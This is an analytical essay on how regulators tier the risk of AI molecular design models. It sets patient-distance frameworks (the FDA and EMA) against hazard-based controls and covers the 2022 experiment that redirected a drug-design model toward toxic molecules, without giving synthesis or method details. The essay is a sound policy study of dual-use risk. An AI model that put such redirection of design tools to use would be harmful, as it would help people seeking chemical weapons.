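# Should AI risk tiers track distance from patients or the hazard of the capability?

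## Two ways to rank the risk of a model that designs molecules

Drug companies and university laboratories use artificial intelligence to propose molecules that might become medicines. Most of this work comes at the start of drug discovery, before anyone has made the molecule or tested it in people. Officials who rank software by the harm its mistakes could do to patients therefore tend to put these models near the bottom of the scale or leave them off it. Officials who worry about weapons consider what someone with bad intentions could do with the model, and a program that can search for molecules with a strong effect on the body can also search for harmful ones. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes how researchers demonstrated this in 2022 by turning a drug-design model toward toxic molecules, none of which they made. The two groups of officials can agree on every fact about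 a model and still rank it differently, because one is considering accidental harm to patients and the other deliberate harm to anyone.

### What the models do

A molecular design model is an AI model that proposes or evaluates small molecules (such as aspirin), proteins or genetic sequences. Some of these models work much like the language models behind chatbots and treat a molecule as a line of text. Others use methods from image generators. Mastropietro and Bajorath (2026), in *From Generative Molecular Design to Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, credit these models with producing large numbers of very varied compounds and making it possible to work on design problems that older machine learning could hardly address. They are less positive about how well people understand the models. Control calculations suggest that a model can reach plausible answers from statistical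 patterns alone, without learning any rule of chemistry or biology. Most of the studies they cite report new methods or applications, and laboratory tests of the results remain fairly rare.

So the model's output is a suggestion. *Redefining drug discovery*, a paper on cancer medicines, calls this a "candidate proposal" because chemists still have to find out whether the molecule is stable, whether they can make it, whether it has any effect in cells and whether it is safe.

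A toxicity predictor, a model that estimates how poisonous a molecule is, helps with that last question. Drug makers normally use it to reject candidates. Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* that drug makers need such a filter because they have far more candidates than they could test in the lab. According to Hagag, Elsayed and Abdelbaky (2026), in *A review on advances in chemical compound toxicology prediction*, missing a toxic molecule can end a development programme or force a company to withdraw a medicine that doctors already prescribe.

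Toxicity predictors miss some toxic effects, and it is not clear that they miss far fewer than they used to. Ebner and colleagues ran newer methods on the original test from a 2015 public contest, in which programs predicted 12 laboratory measures of toxicity, and found that the contest's winner still ranks among the best.

A predictor that can mark a molecule as poisonous, so that a chemist can discard it, necessarily contains information about which molecules are poisonous. In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) call accurate predictors critical for preventing accidental harm from newly designed compounds. They also class toxicity as sensitive information, in the same group as high explosives and the precursors of nuclear and biological weapons.

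This property is usually called dual use, meaning that the same thing can serve beneficial and harmful ends. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that a model that can design antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus better at attaching to the cells it infects. The scientists who signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* expect advances in AI both to speed up vaccine development and to lower the barriers for people who want to cause an outbreak. But the label alone does little to distinguish levels of risk. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes scientific knowledge as "commonly dual-use", and a rule covering everything with a conceivable harmful use would cover most of chemistry.

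### Hazard, exposure and risk

Regulators distinguish between hazard, exposure and risk. *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*, a guide from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), illustrates the difference with a tiger. The hazard is the tiger's capacity to injure a person badly, which it has wherever it is. Exposure is contact with the tiger. Risk combines the hazard with the likelihood of harm, so it is low while the tiger is in a zoo enclosure and high for someone who meets one in the wild. Similarly, *Hazard vs. Risk*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), describes a shark in the sea as a hazard and swimming with it as a risk.

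Neither example includes anyone who wants the animal to get out. A zoo can estimate how often a bolt fails, but it would have a much harder time estimating how often a visitor will decide to open the cage. A regulator estimating how likely software is to be misused has the same difficulty.

Medicine makers use a similar definition. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023), which covers drug quality from development to distribution, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It adds that an evaluation of risk should "ultimately link to the protection of the patient" and that the effort put into managing a risk should be proportionate to its size. The guideline also acknowledges that people will have different harms in mind and will assign them different probabilities. An evaluation focused on protecting the patient leaves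 out the risk that someone else will be deliberately poisoned.

A use-based tier sets the level of control by the purpose a model serves and the people its errors would affect. For medicines, the tier depends largely on distance from patients, meaning how many later tests and decisions stand between a model's output and a person receiving a drug. A hazard-based control applies because of what a model, a material or an experiment could do, regardless of its owner's stated purpose.

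### Error and misuse

A model that designs molecules can cause harm through error or misuse. An error harms a patient when the tool fails at its purpose, as when a toxicity predictor passes a poisonous molecule and nobody notices until someone has taken it. Misuse occurs when the tool works well for someone with a harmful purpose. Improving the model's accuracy reduces error but doesn't prevent misuse, and may make it easier, since the misuser also benefits from an accurate tool.

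Distance from patients is a good defence against error. *The Drug Development Process*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out what the agency expects between a candidate and a pharmacy: laboratory and animal tests, trials in people, a review of all the data, and monitoring for as long as the drug is on sale. The trials grow as confidence in the candidate grows, from 20 to 100 people in the first phase to as many as several hundred patients in the second and 300 to 3,000 in the third, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Only about 10% of the candidates that enter the first phase win approval, a figure that *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* takes from the most comprehensive analyses of trial results. The tracker also reports that no drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval as of October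 2026.

Candidates drop out because they don't work or won't sell, as well as because they are unsafe, so the 10% figure does not measure how many of a model's mistakes the system catches. The system is also imperfect. Hagag and colleagues mention drugs that proved toxic in people after animal studies had given no sign of it, and such drugs can harm the volunteers in an early trial. Still, a bad suggestion from a computer has to get past many sceptical professionals before it can hurt a patient.

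Someone planning a poisoning never enters that process, so the tests that catch errors don't stop them, but they face other obstacles. Campbell and colleagues describe a chain that runs from intending harm through choosing a means, designing it, making it, testing it and deploying it. Each step takes some mix of expertise, equipment and money. A molecular design model helps mainly with the design step, and how much that matters depends on who is using it. Campbell and colleagues distinguish ordinary laypeople, committed small groups with some resources, and states. Their example of a committed group is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Campbell and colleagues aim their proposals at laypeople and small groups, because a state might well rebuild whatever data or models others had locked away.

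Misuse also requires steps between the design and the harm, and sceptics point to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that someone would have to make and test an AI-generated biological design to learn whether it had any practical value, or posed any danger, beyond the model's prediction. This is a fair point about how dangerous today's tools are, but it doesn't support ranking them by distance from patients, because the clinical trials a regulator would count are not among the steps that slow down a poisoner.

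### The case for each approach

Before the question arose for AI, toxicologists and campaigners had already been arguing for years about whether to regulate chemicals by hazard or by risk. *The codification of hazard* traces the question to an article by Löfstedt. One problem Löfstedt raised was that countries opportunistically use hazard to ban chemicals that don't matter to their economies and switch to risk for the ones they want to keep.

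The best argument for looking at use is that it keeps regulation in proportion to risk. Twenty experts who met in Berlin in November 2025 made this argument for chemicals in *Regulation of chemicals demands assessment of risks rather than identification of hazards* (Marx-Stoelting, Ritz and colleagues, 2026). They write that every substance can be hazardous at some dose, so identifying a hazard does little to predict whether anyone will be harmed. Their examples are ethanol and iodine, which hospitals rely on as disinfectants. If EU regulators classified either as, say, a cause of cancer, the EU's law on disinfectants and pesticides would ban it for that use, but factories could still use it as an industrial chemical.

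The argument largely applies to software too. A rule that covered every model with information about poisons would cover every decent toxicity predictor, and a graduate student screening out bad drug candidates would face the same controls as someone who intends harm. Use-based tiers leave that student alone and direct inspections to models that help decide what a patient receives. In toxicology, *AI snake oil?* also favours regulating AI by use case, because AI's value depends on data quality, validation and context of use. Even Hanke and colleagues, who want hazard-based review of biological models, say that most such models pose no substantial risk and want a trigger narrow enough to exclude them.

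The case for ranking by hazard is that a regulator can't work out a risk without knowing who comes into contact with what, and often nobody knows. *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026), from ChemSec, a group that campaigns against toxic chemicals, points out that the authorities do not even know where all hazardous chemicals are in use. It gives the example of bisphenol A, an ingredient of plastics. Europe's food safety authority set a tolerable daily intake in 2006, cut it tenfold in 2015, and cut it again by a factor of 20,000 in 2023, while people went on absorbing the chemical. Acting on hazard takes much less data, as *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* also argues, so regulators can act sooner.

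ChemSec goes too far when it says there is not one example of the EU acting too early or too forcefully on harmful chemicals, since an organisation with its aims was unlikely to find one. But bisphenol A is a real case, while the other side's example, a ban on ethanol, is hypothetical.

The argument from ignorance looks stronger for molecular design models than for plastics, because scientists can at least measure a chemical in blood or river water. To assess misuse, a regulator would need to know what strangers intend, and once a developer has put a model online for anyone to download, nobody can see who is running it or why. The regulator is left with developers' own accounts, which vary. *FlashMol* (2026), which presents a faster molecule generator, acknowledges that people could in principle direct that speed toward harmful compounds, including "weaponisable" ones. *On the Selectivity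 of Generative Models in Structure-Based Drug Design* (2026) answers a standard checklist question about safeguards with a one-sentence justification, stating that its data and models "are not high risk for misuse". Both statements may well be accurate, but a regulator who had only the statements could not check them.

But hazard is also hard to measure. A laboratory can test a chemical for toxicity, but nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until someone has built and evaluated it. Hanke and colleagues admit that the reviews they propose face this problem, so they would have developers make a reasonable forecast.

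Regulators can use both approaches at different steps. Under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, governments select chemicals mainly by their hazards, then consider specific uses when deciding on exemptions. *A Hazard-Based Approach Enables the Efficient Identification of Chemicals of Concern* recommends the same order for plastics.

### What a rule can attach to

Whichever approach a government prefers, its rule has to take hold of something. There are at least six candidates.

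| What the rule attaches to | An example |
|---|---|
| A use | Stricter checks on a model that helps set a patient's dose than on one that sorts early candidates |
| A user | Access only for people whose identity and credentials the developer has verified |
| A model | Tests for hazardous capabilities before release |
| Training data | Limits on who may obtain data about poisons or dangerous pathogens |
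| An experiment | Review of laboratory work that could make an organism more dangerous |
| A physical material | Checks on orders for synthetic DNA and on the customers who place them |

What a rule restricts matters as much as how strict it is. A rule about uses depends on people describing their purposes honestly, or on an inspector being able to see what they do. A rule about users is a little more reliable, since a developer can verify an identity more easily than a motive. Rules about models and data both apply before anyone states a purpose, but they differ in reach. Campbell and colleagues note that people with access to sensitive data can build their own models, which no restriction on existing models will cover.

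A rule about models must also describe the danger. Governments have often relied on lists of named pathogens, which are easy to follow. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues propose keeping lists for controlling whole organisms but judging AI models by their capabilities, because a list cannot include an organism that nobody has designed yet.

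Experiments and materials come later in the chain, when a design has to be physically made and tested. Much of US policy applies at this stage. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy against high-risk life-science research, and in November it issued another on screening orders for synthetic DNA. According to the Congressional Research Service, the July policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of design software, unless it involves a country or other entity of concern. The Service also reads the November policy as placing duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of design tools. Medicines regulators focus on the use, at the other end of the table.

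## Medicines regulators: risk measured by the effect on patients

Companies need evidence to persuade a regulator to approve a medicine, and AI now produces some of that evidence. The FDA's drug centre received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The agency has since drafted advice on how thoroughly companies should check their models, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has set out its own views. Both agencies rank models mainly by how an error could affect patients or the regulator's decision.

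### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A model might predict how the body will process a drug, sort reports of side effects or help choose manufacturing conditions. Even a final version of the document would only be advice, and a company could take a different approach that complied with the law.

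The FDA wants companies to show that a model is credible, meaning that there is evidence for trusting it in one particular job. It proposes seven steps:

1. Define the question the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering that question. The company should also state whether it will use other evidence, such as animal studies.
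3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The risk assessment in step 3 determines how much work the later steps involve. It combines two ratings, which the company makes separately. Model influence is how much the model's evidence counts relative to the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the answer were wrong, taking into account the severity and probability of the harm. Model risk goes up as either rating goes up. The FDA shows this as a grid and expects companies and its own staff to use expert judgement when placing a model on it.

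The main concepts come from an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for physics-based models of medical devices. The worry with such models is that they will give wrong answers, and the FDA has kept that focus.

### Drug A and Drug B

The FDA works through two hypothetical cases. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. Those trials suggested that some people were at low risk. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify those people from their lab values and other characteristics, and to send them home after a dose. The model alone would decide who leaves, so its influence is high. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment, and the model risk is therefore high.

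Drug B is an injectable medicine that comes in multi-dose vials. The manufacturer wants an AI system to check from images that every vial contains the right amount. A badly filled vial could lead to a medication error, so the consequence is high here too. But the factory also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before releasing it. That independent check makes the model's influence low, so the model risk is medium.

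The two cases differ only in how much other evidence there is. The FDA wants a company to judge the consequence without regard to how it uses the model, so the company can't do much to change it. But it can reduce the model's influence by adding another source of evidence, which the FDA offers as one remedy when a model turns out not to be credible enough for its risk. The company could also test the model more rigorously, add training data, add other safeguards, change the modelling approach or give up using the model for that purpose.

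The rating also affects how much information the FDA requests. It may ask for very little about some low-risk models. For a high-risk model, it may ask for more, including how the company built the model, what data went into it, and how it performed on data not used to develop it.

All of these ratings apply to the job a model does. The same software could be high-risk in one trial and low-risk in another, and a simple statistical model would get the same rating as a very large neural network if both did the same job with the same supporting evidence.

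### Drug discovery is outside the FDA's draft

The FDA states that its guidance "does not address" the use of AI models in drug discovery. It also leaves out AI that only makes a company more efficient, for instance by helping to write a submission, provided this has no effect on patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. A footnote acknowledges that the life cycle of a drug generally includes discovery. For the purposes of the guidance, however, the FDA defines the life cycle as the nonclinical, clinical, postmarketing and manufacturing phases. (Nonclinical work is the laboratory and animal testing that comes before trials in people.)

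So a molecular design model that proposes candidates does not get a low rating from the FDA. It gets no rating.

A toxicity predictor could fall inside or outside the FDA's scope, depending on its use. A chemist who uses one to discard unpromising molecules is doing discovery, which is outside the scope. If a company offered the same predictor's output to the agency in place of some animal data, the seven steps would apply. The FDA's examples of AI within its scope include reducing the number of toxicology studies in animals. The agency encourages companies that are unsure about such cases to contact it early.

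The FDA does not appear to have finalised or replaced the draft by December 2026. The FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which lists its drug centre's plans for the year, includes new advice on AI in manufacturing but no revised version of the 2025 document. This is weak evidence by itself, since the agenda covers only new and revised drafts, not final versions. A July update added guidance on software assurance for AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). These plans also concern the later stages of a drug's life.

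Staff changes may have slowed the FDA's work on AI. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer had both left. The acting commissioner said AI was still a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, whom the FDA had named as a contact for the 2025 draft, told Bilodeau it was unclear who was now leading the agency's overall work on AI.

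Following an executive order, the FDA has used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in new documents since 16 November 2026. Both terms refer to the same technology. The FDA (2026) says that existing guidance remains in effect as written, so the new term does not change what the draft covers.

### The EMA's two labels

The EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, adopted in September 2024, covers drug discovery and uses two labels for AI that needs close attention. "High patient risk" applies where errors affect the safety of people or animals (the EMA also regulates veterinary medicines). "High regulatory impact" applies where the model substantially influences a regulator's decision, for example by affecting the main result of a late-stage trial.

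The EMA writes that using AI in drug discovery can have "low regulatory impact if non-optimal performance only affects the developer". If a model suggests a useless molecule, the drug company loses time and money, and the regulator has no reason to step in.

When a company submits results from drug discovery as part of the evidence for review, the EMA expects it to follow the principles for nonclinical development and to check its models and data for bias against people whose genetic make-up differs from the majority's. An EMA reviewer could therefore examine a discovery model, but only because the company used its results as evidence.

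The EMA bases its expectations on the damage that an error could do. Distance from patients is a good summary of this approach, but the expectations don't always rise as a drug gets closer to patients. In early trials, AI that analyses data is often low-risk, but a model that chooses someone's dose or treatment can pose a high risk to patients. In late-stage trials, the company must freeze its models before anyone finds out which participants received which treatment, and it can't let them keep learning during the trial. Once a drug is on sale, the EMA becomes more relaxed about some uses, even though far more people are taking the drug. Models that sort reports of side effects may keep learning from new ones, provided the company monitors their performance.

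Some design models work close to the patient. The EMA's examples of AI in precision medicine include designing new variants of a product to suit an individual. The agency puts AI applications that affect who should receive a medicine, or at what dose, in both of its high categories. It can therefore have little interest in a molecule-design model in one setting and scrutinize it closely in another, even though the model's design capability is the same.

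### The industry's view and the joint principles

Drug companies largely like this arrangement. EFPIA (2024), the federation that represents Europe's research-based drug industry, wants the EMA to oversee AI in medicine development and to judge risk by the specific context of use. It argues that oversight should apply where AI may affect a regulatory decision or the balance between a medicine's benefits and risks. (The key sentence in its position paper has a stray "not" in it, which reverses the meaning, but the sentence after it makes the intention clear.)

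EFPIA gives discovery as an example of an area outside the EMA's remit, citing the line about performance that affects only the developer. This goes further than the EMA, which wrote that discovery *can* have low regulatory impact under a certain condition and then explained what should happen when that condition isn't met.

The two also disagree about disclosure. For a high-risk use in a clinical trial, the EMA may ask for a model's full architecture, its training data and the logs from its development, unless it has already approved the method for that use. EFPIA calls such demands disproportionate and says they could expose trade secrets and compromise patients' privacy. It has an obvious commercial interest in limiting disclosure, but one of its objections is practical and harder to dismiss. It points out that drug companies often get their AI from outside suppliers and may have no right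 to hand over the code.

In January 2026 the two regulators agreed on ten principles, listed in the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). They call for checks and oversight in proportion to the context of use and the model risk. The FDA's draft is built around the same two ideas. Other principles cover documentation, data quality, cybersecurity and monitoring a model over time. None of the ten mentions misuse of a model to cause harm.

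The principles are not formal guidance, as McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* points out, and they probably add little to what companies already do. Joe Franklin, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, said companies were already building many of these considerations into how they govern AI (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). It is also a little unclear whether the principles apply to drug discovery. The EMA's announcement describes them as covering every phase from early research onwards, but the document itself lists the same four phases as the FDA's draft.

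### Why the approach works for errors

Suppose a company did put a discovery model through the FDA's risk assessment. If the model were used to choose which of several hundred molecules the chemists should make first, its output might be the only basis for the choice, so its influence would be high. But a wrong answer would waste only a few weeks of laboratory work, so the consequence would be low. If the model were used to help judge whether a molecule is safe enough to give to a volunteer, the consequence would be high, but its influence would be low because the decision depends mostly on laboratory and animal tests. The risk should not come out as high in either case. Leaving discovery out therefore saves thousands of researchers from doing an assessment whose result is fairly predictable.

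This reasoning depends on the later tests taking place. Both regulators hope that AI will reduce animal testing by predicting toxicity better. But if a toxicity predictor replaces an animal study, it removes one of the tests that would have caught its mistakes. The FDA's method can account for this, because it rates a model's influence higher when there is less other evidence. The EMA similarly wants careful testing of models that help a company design the first trial in people. A use-based tier can reflect such changes as long as someone repeats the assessment when the use changes.

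If a predictor wrongly marks a good molecule as poisonous, chemists may never make it, and later tests can't catch the error. Patients then miss out on a medicine that nobody knows about, so poor performance in discovery can affect them as well as the developer. Still, it is hard to see what a medicines regulator could do about a drug that doesn't exist, and developers already have good reason to avoid throwing away promising candidates.

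### A model that works as its misuser intends

The objection to these scales is that they count harm only when a model fails. The FDA defines model risk as the possibility that a model's output leads to an incorrect decision with a bad outcome, and adds that this is "not risk intrinsic to the model". If a molecular design model gives a malicious user the poison they asked for, there is no incorrect decision to rate, however many people the poison could kill. The EMA's definition of high patient risk also refers to errors, so it excludes this case too.

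A poisoner would bypass the seven steps in the FDA's draft just as they would bypass clinical trials. The draft would not have applied to the 2022 experiment with toxic molecules even if it had existed then, because the researchers used a discovery tool, which it does not cover.

Both agencies consider hostile outsiders, but as people who attack a company's systems or data. The FDA mentions cybersecurity in a footnote, as a risk outside the guidance that companies should still consider. The EMA warns that someone might extract patients' personal information from a trained model and wants companies to check whether this could realistically happen.

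Measures that help catch errors can make misuse easier. The EMA encourages companies to publish their models in an open repository before using them in a late-stage trial, so that other people can review them. This is sensible for software that analyses trial results, which would be little help to someone who wanted to poison people. But publishing a model that can design toxic molecules would let anyone get a copy. The EMA doesn't recommend that, but its two labels give developers no reason to treat the two models differently.

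### The limits of the agencies' job

The agencies can reasonably reply that weapons are not their responsibility. The FDA's draft covers the safety, effectiveness and quality of drugs. The EMA says its scrutiny of a use of AI will depend on whether that use falls within its remit or that of national medicines regulators. When a medicines regulator accepts a use of AI, it is not certifying that the system cannot help someone make a weapon.

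On this view, the agencies' silence about misuse does not mean they have found design models safe. The FDA has not assessed discovery models at all. When the EMA describes discovery as potentially "low regulatory impact", it means that a model may have little effect on the agency's own decisions, not that the model is harmless. It is therefore a misreading to cite either document as evidence that a molecular design model is low-risk in general.

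Adding a question about misuse to the FDA's seven steps probably wouldn't help much. The agency would be asking companies seeking approval for a medicine, often years after the design work ended, and they are among the people least likely to be planning a poisoning. The question could still be of some use, since someone could steal or leak a company's model. But a university group that puts a design model online and never develops a drug would not have to answer it.

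The reply is a good defence of the agencies, but a much weaker one of a government that relies solely on their tiers to govern AI in drug design, because nobody may then be responsible for the job that falls outside their remit. EFPIA's position would leave Europe with some of this problem. The federation wants the EMA to oversee AI in medicine development, regards discovery as outside the EMA's remit, and maintains that the EU's AI Act exempts systems used solely for medicines research and development. If all three points held, neither the EMA nor the authorities that enforce the AI Act would have a say over a drug company's molecular design model until its results appeared in an application.

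## The 2022 experiment that turned a drug-design model toward toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. It uses a molecular design model for the kind of early work that the FDA's draft leaves out. In 2020 the organisers of an international conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

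The conference is part of Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss series that began in 2014. Spiez Laboratory, the federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, runs the series with a research centre at ETH Zurich. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) explain that the organisers choose speakers whose research could affect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. They report that the question "What harm could your research do?" has led many participants to rethink their work.

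Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist there, had no ready answer. Urbina told the magazine Chemistry World that the invitation initially puzzled the team because their work was meant to create medicines. They eventually chose to reverse the aim of the search, so that the model looked for toxic molecules. The company presented the result at the conference in 2021. Ekins and Urbina then wrote a commentary on it with Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the commentary in March 2022.

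### Forty thousand predictions

In less than six hours, the model produced about 40,000 candidate molecules. They included VX, a nerve agent so poisonous that a few salt-sized grains can kill a person, and other known chemical warfare agents. Many of the rest were new, and the company's software predicted that some of them would be more toxic than VX.

The researchers did not make or test any of these molecules. The known agents are dangerous, but the toxicity of the new molecules is only predicted. Some accounts present this prediction as fact. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), for example, describes 40,000 molecules "that were highly toxic". *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes more carefully that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such a tool and how many candidates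 the search will then return, but did not show that the new molecules are poisonous.

The authors were surprised by the result and by never having considered the possibility. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote, although they had already worked on Ebola and neurotoxins. Urbina told Scientific American that the experience felt "a little surreal" because the run was so similar to the company's ordinary work. He looked for guidelines on the ethical use of machine learning in chemistry and found none. He contrasted this with papers on new language models, some of which included a page and a half on misuse.

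Shahar Avin, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies how to reduce extreme risks, told Chemistry World that he was less surprised by the finding than by the drug discovery community's shock at it. He thought that checking one's own tool for harmful uses should have been a fairly natural test. The team thought of it only as an afterthought, which he said showed how far behind the field was. That criticism seems fair, though the company did run the test and tell people about it.

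### What the researchers disclosed

After seeing the predictions, Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program. They decided not to narrow the list further, even on a computer, and not to test anything. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that this was the right decision, and that once they felt they could demonstrate a potential threat, they had an obligation not to push it further.

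The researchers published the fact that the exercise had worked, but their commentary left out the list of molecules and the details of the method. The journal's reviewers could see more about the method than its readers could. The researchers also briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Lentzos hoped the research would be a useful "springboard for policy development".

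Because the team withheld the list, nobody outside it can investigate how toxic the molecules really are. The chemical weapons specialist Marc-Michael Blum points this out in the *Compendium on artificial intelligence, non-proliferation and disarmament* (2025), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Readers have to take the central result partly on trust. The team was still right to withhold the list, because publishing 40,000 suggestions for poisons would have made them available to people who might misuse them as well as to scientists who wanted to check them.

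In January 2023, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues shared further details of the experiment in *AI in drug discovery*. They compared their experience with that of other scientists who had developed powerful technologies without understanding how people might misuse them. The comparison is useful, but it also shows how hard it is to decide what to disclose, because a warning without detail is difficult to assess and each added detail may help someone who wants to do harm.

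### What they recommended

Many of the commentary's recommendations are meant to get scientists thinking about misuse earlier. According to King's College London, these include discussion at major conferences, statements about broader impact in applications to funders and review boards, and better ethics training for university students, including those in computing. The authors also wanted companies that use AI in drug discovery to agree on a code of conduct, and they suggested a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes.

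The authors also suggested that developers check people's credentials before giving them models, code or data that would be easy to misuse. A developer could instead keep a model on its own computers and let outsiders send it requests through an interface. Ekins told Scientific American that such an interface could return only molecules designed to minimise toxicity. The developer could also limit who used it and how many molecules they could generate at once. The company planned to put similar restrictions on any model it opened to the public.

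These controls would apply to users and models regardless of how close a model is to a patient. They would work best for a company like Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which sells its software and decides who gets it. They would do nothing about a model that someone else had already made free to download. They also conflict with scientists' habit of sharing, as Urbina acknowledged. He told Chemistry World that he was "a big proponent" of publishing datasets, but that new US guidelines on data sharing did not contain a single sentence about misuse. He planned to discuss misuse in all of his future papers.

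The four authors published a one-page follow-up, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (2022), in the same journal in July. In August, Ekins and Lentzos appeared on a Lawfare Institute podcast, *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022), to discuss why governments need to be more proactive about regulating machine-learning software. Regulation goes further than asking scientists to be more careful, because codes of conduct and ethics lectures only reach people who are willing to listen.

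### The critics

Some critics doubted the predictions. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a perspective on AI in drug design, reports that models that predict a molecule's properties often struggle with unfamiliar cases because their data are sparse or biased. The new molecules in the 2022 results were unfamiliar cases. Also, whether the goal is a toxin or a medicine, a search that keeps the highest-scoring molecules will pick up ones that the predictor has overrated along with any that deserve their scores.

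Urbina conceded that there would be "a number of false positives", but he still thought it a real possibility that at least one candidate was more potent than VX. The known warfare agents in the results gave him some confidence that the model had learned what mattered for this type of toxicity. His argument is reasonable and makes it hard to dismiss the whole list as noise. But an attacker would gain little from a computer's rediscovery of VX, and nobody has confirmed the toxicity of the molecules that would be new to an attacker.

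A second group of critics doubted that an attacker would have much use for a new poison. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee who writes about scientific ethics, told Chemistry World that existing chemical weapons are already very toxic, so it was not clear that more toxic ones would make "any qualitative difference". Blum replied to the commentary in June 2022 with "No chemical killer AI (yet)", which argued, according to his summary in SIPRI's compendium, that developing new agents would be unreliable and unnecessary, and probably a waste of resources. Recent attacks support his argument. The people who tried to kill Sergei Skripal in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in 2020 used nerve agents, and the Syrian government used sarin and chlorine many times during the civil war.

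Invernizzi, who co-wrote the commentary, seems to have accepted much of this. In an article published six months later, Brackmann, Invernizzi and colleagues call the experiment a wake-up call, but add that people should consider it in a wider context, because using a traditional agent is easier than developing a new one. They also note that a new chemical would still count as a chemical weapon if someone used it as one.

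The third criticism is that designing a molecule is the easy part of developing a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology would readily help to develop a weapon. Chris Bassil, a cancer researcher, argues in Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* that obstacles such as stability, raw materials and manufacturing partly explain why AI hasn't produced miracle drugs. He thinks they will probably prevent apocalyptic poisons too, at least in the near term.

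Bassil's comparison is only partly convincing. A poisoner would ignore regulatory oversight, one of the obstacles he lists, and would not need a molecule that treats a disease without harming the patient. The slow progress of AI-designed medicines is therefore weaker evidence about poisons than he suggests. But the 2022 exercise did not reduce the practical difficulties of making and handling a dangerous substance.

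The authors answered that many companies make chemicals to order and that this business is poorly regulated. If they were right, an attacker might not have to do all the work alone. But this supports better checks on chemical suppliers at least as much as controls on design models. Elana Fertig, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University who had no part in the work, told Scientific American that producing so many candidates so easily could still speed up the process, even if the later steps were hard.

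Urbina and Ekins presented their work as a first step in drawing attention to misuse, not as proof that an attack was likely. Ekins said that he didn't want to portray the tools as bad, because they "have a lot of value". The critics mostly argued that the exercise had not demonstrated a practical route to a weapon, which is compatible with the pair's main claim that their field had not been thinking about misuse.

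### Later assessments

In his chapter for SIPRI's compendium, written in early 2025, Blum still thought that the drawbacks of new agents would deter many attackers, especially those without a state behind them. But he added that AI might help with other parts of making a chemical weapon besides the most obvious one, inventing a molecule. He noted that there were no real cases from which to judge how realistic any of this was. He recommended that governments prepare new rules but wait to put them into force until they understood the risks and benefits more fully.

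Blum also objected to the attention that biological weapons were getting. OpenAI said in 2024 that it concentrated on biological threats because they had the lowest barriers to entry, which Blum called "highly debateable and probably wrong". His doubts about AI-designed nerve agents therefore should not reassure anyone about chemical weapons in general, which worry him partly because the existing ones are within reach of more people.

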